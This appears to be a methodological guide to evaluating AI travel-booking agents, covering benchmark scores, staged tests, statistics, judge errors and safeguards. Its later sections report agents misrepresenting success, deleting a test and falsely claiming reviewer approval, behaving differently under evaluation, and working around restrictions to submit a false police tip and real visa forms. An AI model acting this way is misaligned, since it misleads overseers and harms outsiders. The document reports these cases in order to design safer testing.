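GPT-6 Astra, the strongest recent model in the WebHarbor experiments, solved nearly all of the test's 306 tasks. The team ran it in two harnesses: one that operates the browser through screenshots, and OpenCode, a general-purpose coding agent with browser tools.

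| Model and harness | Passed by the program | Passed by the agent judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, screenshot harness | 86.7% | 95.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenCode | 83.0% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.5, screenshot harness | 26.9% | 27.4% |
| GPT-5.5, OpenCode | 79.7% | 90.7% |

The paper reports that Astra scored above 95% on both measures, but its results show this only for the agent judge, an AI agent that reviews each run. The program accepted 9 to 13 percentage points fewer runs. The program may have rejected some valid solutions, or the agent judge may have been too lenient. Either way, Astra solved most of the test, which leaves little room to measure further improvement.

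GPT-5.5's pass rate under the program was almost three times as high in OpenCode as in the screenshot harness on the same tasks. Most differences between leading models are far smaller, so comparing scores from different harnesses can mislead.

WebHarbor gives no live score for Astra. The newest OpenAI model it lists with scores on both live benchmarks is GPT-5, released in August 2025, which scored 90.6% on WebVoyager and 57.7% on Online-Mind2Web. Google's computer-use preview scored 88.6% and 57.3%. These figures also exclude invalid runs.

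Astra's 95.4% on replicas is 5 points above GPT-5's score on one live benchmark and 38 points above its score on another. Using the program's score of 86.7% instead puts Astra 4 points below GPT-5 on the first benchmark. These differences do not measure how Astra's performance would change on live sites, because the model, tasks and judge all differ. ClawBench's much lower scores on live purchases and reservations do not measure that change either, because ClawBench uses yet another set of tasks and another harness.

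## How to test an agent for live booking

A developer should test a booking agent in stages that each add one difficulty, which is safer than starting with real purchases. If success drops from one stage to the next, the new difficulty is the likely cause.

### Seven tests, from planning to purchase

| Test | What it can establish | What it still omits | Main cost | Result that should stop progress |
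|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Frozen planning | The agent finds valid trips and recognises impossible ones | Any change during the task | Building data with known answers | The rate of valid plans may be below the target |
| 2. Scripted changes | It notices a sell-out or price rise and repairs the plan | Time pressure | Working out the right response to each change | It often relies on outdated information or drops earlier requirements |
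| 3. Replica with a running clock and competing buyers | It is fast enough for a given rate of sell-outs | Real demand and real pages | Waiting, since a 30-minute task takes 30 minutes | Success is below the target at the sell-out rate expected in live use |
| 4. Injected faults | It copes with failed pages and lost replies | Suppliers' real responses | Testing each fault at each stage of a booking | Any duplicate order |
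| 5. Supplier's test system | Its orders are valid, and it understands refusals and confirmations | Real stock, public web pages and bot checks | Agreements and technical work with each supplier | Any report of a booking that the supplier has no record of |
| 6. Live browsing with the last request blocked | It can prepare the right order on real pages | The replies of the supplier and the bank | Consent from sites, monitoring and blocked runs | Any order that gets past the block |
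| 7. A few supervised purchases | The whole process can work, including tickets and refunds | Rare errors | Money, staff time and rooms taken off sale | Any purchase that differs from what a person approved |

The targets depend on the service. A company whose customers check every order can tolerate more planning errors than one whose agent pays by itself. After fixing a fault, the developer should repeat the earlier tests as well. For example, an agent that now asks about every price change may be too slow for the third test.

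The planning test needs many versions of each trip, or an agent could pass it from memory. D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recorded a leading model's successful runs and wrote a script that repeats the same clicks without looking at the screen. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks with fixed starting states, the script scored 71.1% and the model 70.6%. DigiWorld, the researchers' own set of 15 phone apps, varies the data, visual theme and opening screen. There the script scored 6.9% and the model 45.7%.

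For the Lisbon trip, designers could vary the dates, prices, order of search results and contents of the basket. A program should check each version to confirm that the answer key is correct and that the basket doesn't already contain the right trip. D'Oro and colleagues judge that REAL has neither automatic checks of this kind nor enough variation.

The same paper explains why pass@k, a common measure, is unsuitable for bookings. Pass@k counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. An agent that succeeds 30% of the time has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts (1 − 0.7⁵). A programmer can generate five programs and keep the one that works, but five attempts to book a hotel could leave the couple with several rooms. Booking tests should therefore report success on the first attempt.

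In the second test, a room might sell out just after the agent opens its page, without the agent being told. Testers also run the same trip without the change to see whether the agent could have booked the room. In the third test, simulated buyers take rooms and seats at random times. The clock should keep running while the model thinks and while the agent waits for the customer. Gaia2's clock includes thinking time, but StoreBench's does not. Testers can also make agents compete with each other, but they then need to adjust the target success rate, because if ten agents each want one of four rooms, at most 40% can succeed.

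For the fourth test, a proxy like the one in WAREX can delay or replace pages. The most important fault to add is the loss of the site's reply after it has accepted an order, because a careless agent will order again. On a replica, the tester can count the orders in the database to check for duplicates.

Many travel suppliers and payment companies offer test systems that accept orders without charging anyone. These suit the fifth test, but they usually take orders directly from software rather than through web pages. An agent that normally uses a browser will need different tools, so the result is weak evidence of how well it fills in forms.

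The sixth test intercepts the final request. The Lisbon trip needs two orders, so the simplest approach is to test the flight and the hotel in separate runs and leave half-completed trips to the fourth and fifth tests.

The last test has to be small because real purchases are expensive. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost $7.51 per task in ClawBench. At that rate, 300 runs with the last request blocked would cost about $2,250, while buying 300 non-refundable Lisbon trips at $2,950 each would cost $885,000. Twenty refundable purchases in a quiet month would be enough to find out whether banks approve the payments, airlines issue the tickets and refunds arrive, but too few to show that serious errors are rare.

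### Making and checking a recent copy of a site

The replica tests are more useful if the copies resemble today's sites. *WebAnything*, from October 2026, describes 244 copies made without manual programming for each site. The recorded cost of model calls averaged $2.63 per site, excluding some calls and other overheads.

An AI system explores the real site in a browser and records its pages, images and fonts, and how each page looks before and after an action. It then writes a working copy of the site and checks it. The software freezes that version, and a separate verifier, which cannot edit the code, tests it against the recorded evidence. If the evidence shows that the copy is wrong, the AI system repairs it. If the evidence is insufficient, the AI system collects more from the real site. The verifier then tests the new version.

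The separate check seems worthwhile. The researchers examined 229 pairs of builder and verifier reports. The builder's own checks had passed in 219 pairs, but the verifier found discrepancies in 39. Only one of those 39 pairs has records confirming that both reports covered exactly the same version, so the figures don't give a reliable rate of errors that the builder missed.

A copied site can look right and still work badly, and for a booking test, how well it works matters more. On five sites that both *WebAnything* and WebHarbor had copied, people compared the two versions of 14 pages without knowing which system had made which. They preferred *WebAnything*'s version of 12 pages and called the other two ties. But its copies passed only 63.3% of the tests of functions such as searches and forms, compared with 76.7% for WebHarbor's.

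One system's copy of the travel site Ctrip supports destination searches, booking drafts and resets. The system gathers information about a site only through a browser, so it can't record what happens after payment unless someone pays. Test designers still have to find out from suppliers how orders fail.

### The same trips on a copy and on the live site

A fully matched test would run each trip on a fresh snapshot of the site and on the live site within the same hour. None of the earlier comparisons between sandbox and live results used this design. The developer can build the snapshot's software in advance, so only the prices and availability have to be new.

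For the Lisbon trip, the test could go as follows:

1. At 10:00, researchers save the flights and rooms that match the request and load them into the copy. A program confirms that at least one trip costs $3,000 or less.
2. At 10:10, the same agent starts on the copy and on the live site, with the same harness, instructions, time limit, network location and login status. Both runs end at the request that would place an order.
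3. The software saves every page the live site shows, with the time. A separate recorder checks prices and stock every minute, preferably through the supplier's own interface, so that it doesn't trigger bot detection.
4. The same judge assesses both final requests without knowing which came from the live site.
5. The agent repeats the trip on the copy, to show how much its results vary by chance.

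Running both versions at the same time also protects the comparison from changes to the model. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports that some providers replace a model's weights without notice while keeping the same name and address.

The instructions on the copy and on the live site have to match closely. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in evaluations and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the evaluation's purpose changed its success rate substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was wrong. A tester who tells the agent on the copy that the test is about staying within budget therefore has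 to tell it the same on the live site.

Suppose researchers run 200 trips this way, and for now count blocked runs as failures:

| | Live success | Live failure |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the copy | 110 | 50 |
| Failure on the copy | 10 | 30 |

The agent succeeds on 80% of trips on the copy and 60% on the live site. Write b for the 50 trips that succeeded only on the copy, c for the 10 that succeeded only live, and n for the 200 trips. The difference and its approximate 95% interval are

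(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

This gives a difference of 20 percentage points, with an interval from 13 to 27. The live site is evidently harder for this agent. To find out why, the researchers need the log of the 50 trips that failed only on the live site.

| What the log shows | Interpretation | Trips in this example |
|---|---|---|
| The site refused the agent or demanded a check it couldn't complete | Access problem | 22 |
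| No acceptable trip was left when the agent acted | The world changed, and no booking was possible | 6 |
| The chosen offer had gone, but an acceptable replacement was on sale | The world changed, and the agent failed to recover | 14 |
| A suitable offer was available throughout | Agent error | 8 |

A better agent could have booked 22 of these trips, the last two groups combined. But the eight agent errors may be unrelated to the live site. If the two runs on the copy disagree on 20 trips, ten in each direction, then about ten of the 50 could be due to chance. Chance failures largely cancel out in the overall difference, but they can still mislead someone reading individual logs.

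Researchers can investigate the 14 failed recoveries by adding the same sell-out to the copy at the same point in the run. If the agent fails again, the sell-out is probably enough to explain the failure. If it recovers, something else on the live site, such as a pop-up or a slow page, may have contributed.

The design works only on sites that allow agents, and United Airlines currently does not. It also needs trips from different weeks and times of day, since 200 runs on one quiet Tuesday would be weak evidence of how an agent performs on a holiday weekend.

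### Measures beyond success

Two agents can each complete 60% of bookings, yet one might report every failure while the other tells customers they have rooms when they don't. The measures below capture such differences, and each needs its own denominator.

| Measure | What to count | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| False completion | Reports of a booking that the supplier has no record of | All reports of a booking |
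| Price above the limit | Trips whose full price exceeds the approved amount | All trips with an order |
| Duplicate orders | Runs with more than one order for the same item | Runs with a late or lost reply, and separately all other runs |
| Recovery after a sell-out | Runs that end with an acceptable booking | Runs in which the chosen item sold out but an acceptable replacement was on sale |
| Asking when necessary | Runs in which the agent stopped and asked | Runs in which the instructions did not settle the choice |
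| Continuing when allowed | Runs in which the agent went ahead without asking | Runs in which the instructions did settle the choice |

The false completion rate is the share of reported bookings that are false, because the customer wants to know how far to trust the message "booked". If an agent attempts 1,000 trips, reports 600 bookings and is wrong about 12, the rate is 2%, although only 1.2% of trips are affected. Testers should also count real bookings that the agent reports as failures.

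Some evidence on how often agents misreport success in real use comes from programming. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2%. One agent deleted a test it couldn't convert, then reported that it had converted the set. The rate for bookings could be quite different, partly because a supplier's order record is easy to check.

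The price compared with the budget has to include taxes, compulsory charges and every order in the trip. It also helps to report how far over budget the agent went, since a $500 overspend is more serious than a $5 one. An order within budget can still have the wrong details. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* found agents using the wrong credit card for flight bookings in a simulated airline test, so the judge should compare the card, names and dates with what the customer approved.

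The last two measures should be reported together, because an agent that always asks would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second. Suppose the agent needs to ask in 40 runs and may continue without asking in 60. If it asks in 36 of the 40 and continues in 48 of the 60, it scores 90% and 80%. Testers should decide before the runs which situations require a question, because after seeing a good purchase they may be too ready to say the agent had permission.

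### How many runs are enough

A success rate from a small test can be far from the agent's true rate. For binary results, D'Oro and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval. If p is the observed rate, n the number of independent runs and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its ends are

[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 51 of ClawBench's 153 tasks, or 33.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 26% to 41%. It completed three of the 13 travel tasks, which gives an interval of about 8% to 50%. That range is too wide to use for choosing an agent for a travel service.

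The more familiar Wald interval, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), works badly for small tests. If an agent fails all 13 tasks, the formula gives an interval from zero to zero, which implies that the agent can never succeed. In a simulation based on DigiWorld results, with three runs per setting, Wald intervals contained the true rate only 25% of the time instead of the intended 95%.

Testers usually hope to see no serious errors. If an error has probability r in each run, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for r gives the highest error rate that the test cannot rule out with 95% confidence if no errors occur, which is about 3/n.

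| Independent runs without a wrongful purchase | Highest rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A company with 100,000 bookings a year and a 1% error rate would make 1,000 wrongful purchases a year, so even 300 test runs without an error may not be enough. If one error occurs during testing, ruling out a 1% rate takes about 473 runs instead of 300. The developer can't fix that error and keep counting, because the repaired agent is a different system and needs a new test.

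Repeated runs of the same trip are not independent. In the DigiWorld results used for the simulation, agents succeeded every time in about 32% of settings and never in the other 68%. When results are this consistent, running each of 30 trips ten times provides little more information about new trips than running each once. A rough correction is to divide the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per trip and ρ is the correlation between them. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, 300 runs are equivalent to about 55 independent runs. Even if none of the 300 runs had an error, the true error rate could then be more than 5%.

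D'Oro and colleagues handle such grouping with a hierarchical bootstrap. A program repeatedly draws tasks at random, then settings within those tasks, then runs within those settings, and recalculates the score each time. The spread of the recalculated scores gives the interval. In their simulation, when the program drew only runs, intervals meant to contain the true score 95% of the time did so 17% of the time. Drawing settings as well raised this to 56%, and adding tasks raised it to 95%.

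Keeping the apps fixed is sensible for comparing models on DigiWorld. A developer making claims about booking sites outside the test should draw sites at random too, which will usually give a wider uncertainty interval.

Comparing agents can require even more data. A test needs about 900 independent trips per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 80% and 85%. Giving both agents the same trips at the same time usually reduces that number, because neither gets an easier set.

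### Errors by the judge

More runs do not remove errors in judging. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared expert labels of 1,302 web-agent runs with the verdicts of automatic judges. A judge's precision is the share of the runs it passed that were real successes, and its recall is the share of real successes that it passed.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Passes compared with real successes |
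|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks' own rules | 83.8% | 55.9% | 33% too few |
| GPT-4o, reading a text description of the final page | 69.8% | 83.1% | 19% too many |

The last column can be calculated from the other two, because passes divided by real successes equals recall divided by precision. These judges date from early 2025, and newer ones may be much better. The human labels weren't perfect either, since a second annotator agreed with the first on 89.3% of the runs checked.

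Precision also depends on how often the agent succeeds, so a developer can't take it from another benchmark. It is better to have people label a random sample of the agent's own runs, then estimate r, the share of good runs that the judge passes, and f, the share of bad runs that it passes. The corrected success rate is

(observed rate − f) / (r − f).

Suppose r = 0.9 and f = 0.1. An observed success rate of 40% becomes 37.5% after correction, but an observed rate of 14% becomes 5%. When success is rare, the corrected rate is sensitive to f. If f were 0.05, the 14% would become about 11%, so the labelled sample needs plenty of failed runs to estimate f accurately.

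Judges are worse at spotting harm. Lù and colleagues also asked whether an agent had taken unnecessary actions that could have unintended side effects. A GPT-4o mini judge had a precision of about 7% on this question, so roughly 13 of every 14 cases it flagged were false alarms, and even its most sensitive version missed almost a quarter of the real cases. For purchases, a program that compares supplier and card records with the approval is a better judge. People can then review the cases that can't be checked against records, such as whether a hotel is "quiet".

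Judging a run in stages can help locate the error. *DynSTEER* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides a run at important milestones and uses simple rules to judge the stages that are going well. Weak or uncertain stages go to a language model, and the worst go to a more expensive specialist judge. In a booking, the stages might be choosing the offer, entering the traveller's details and placing the order. On one benchmark, this method separated the tested models' scores by 85% more than judging the whole run at once. Wider separation is useful only if the models are ranked correctly, and it doesn't show that the verdicts agree better with people's.

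### Protecting people outside the test

Even tests that don't involve purchases can affect outsiders. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude acted on real websites in ways the company had not intended. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a false tip.

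Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions prohibited logins, new accounts, personal data, purchases and destructive submissions, but not submitting forms in general. The model sent the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic found out 72 days later, on 28 September. The site had marked the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators.

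Another case is closer to a booking test. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that a model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped just before submission. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that agents sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department after their practice environments failed to load. If that account is right, a broken replica of the site led agents to act on the real one.

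Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact. It attributes most of them to "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it couldn't complete a task. It has suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Its new tools blocked every case described in the report, but new cases are harder to catch.

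A replica used for booking tests should have no connection to the public internet, so that a missing page produces only an error. On live sites, the software should block every request that could change something unless the testers have specifically allowed it, and it has to do so before the request leaves the test system. Blocking only a list of prohibited actions is weaker, as the police form shows. *DynSTEER* can stop a hazardous action as soon as the agent attempts it, but only if someone has defined it as hazardous.

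Each run should use a separate account, opened with the site's consent and containing no saved cards or personal messages. Then, if an agent confuses two customers or tries to reuse an old booking, the mistake affects only test accounts.

Testers can control spending by issuing a card that works once, at one seller, for the approved amount. The Lisbon trip would need one card for the flights and another for the hotel. The testers also need a spending limit for the whole experiment, because ten agents with $3,000 each can spend $30,000 before anyone reads a log. They also need to limit the number of rooms and seats the agents book, so that real travelers can still book them.

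A person should approve each real order, and the payment system has to record that approval itself instead of relying on the agent's report. In Zhang's study, some coding agents falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work.

Cleanup starts with a list of every order, account and form the test created. Staff should compare the list with card and supplier records each day, cancel what they can and keep each case open until the refund arrives. They should tell affected sites promptly about any mistake. A 72-day delay would extend past many hotels' free-cancellation periods.

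Before the first live run, the team can check its safeguards by sending forbidden requests to its own server. If the safeguards block all 300 of 300 varied, independent attempts, probably fewer than 1% of similar requests would get through. If they miss any, the agent should stay offline until the team has fixed the problem and repeated the check.

### A short reporting template

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) points out that "safer than its predecessor" means only that a model scored better on tests somebody built. Likewise, a claim that an agent can book travel means only that it did well on somebody's tests, so a published score should come with enough detail for readers to see what the developer tested. The entries below are for a hypothetical agent in the sixth test.

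| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | How often the agent prepares a correct flight or hotel order on 12 named sites |
| Agent | Exact model version, harness, instructions, tools and time limit |
| Test conditions | Live sites, 2–20 November 2026, from Toronto, with each site's permission |
| End point | A correct final request, which the software blocks |
| Runs | 300 trips, one attempt each, with no human help |
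| Main result | 150 of 300 correct (50%), with a 95% interval of 41% to 59% after resampling sites and trips |
| Blocked runs | 60, counted as failures; 150 of 240 correct (63%) without them |
| Other measures | 2 of 190 order requests above the approved price; asked in 36 of the 40 runs where a question was necessary |
| Judge | A program for prices and dates, and a language model for other requirements; people checked 100 runs and disagreed on 5 |
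| Effects on outsiders | No orders placed; two accidental newsletter sign-ups, both cancelled the same day |
| Not tested | Supplier refusals, declined cards, trips with two orders, and sites that prohibit agents |
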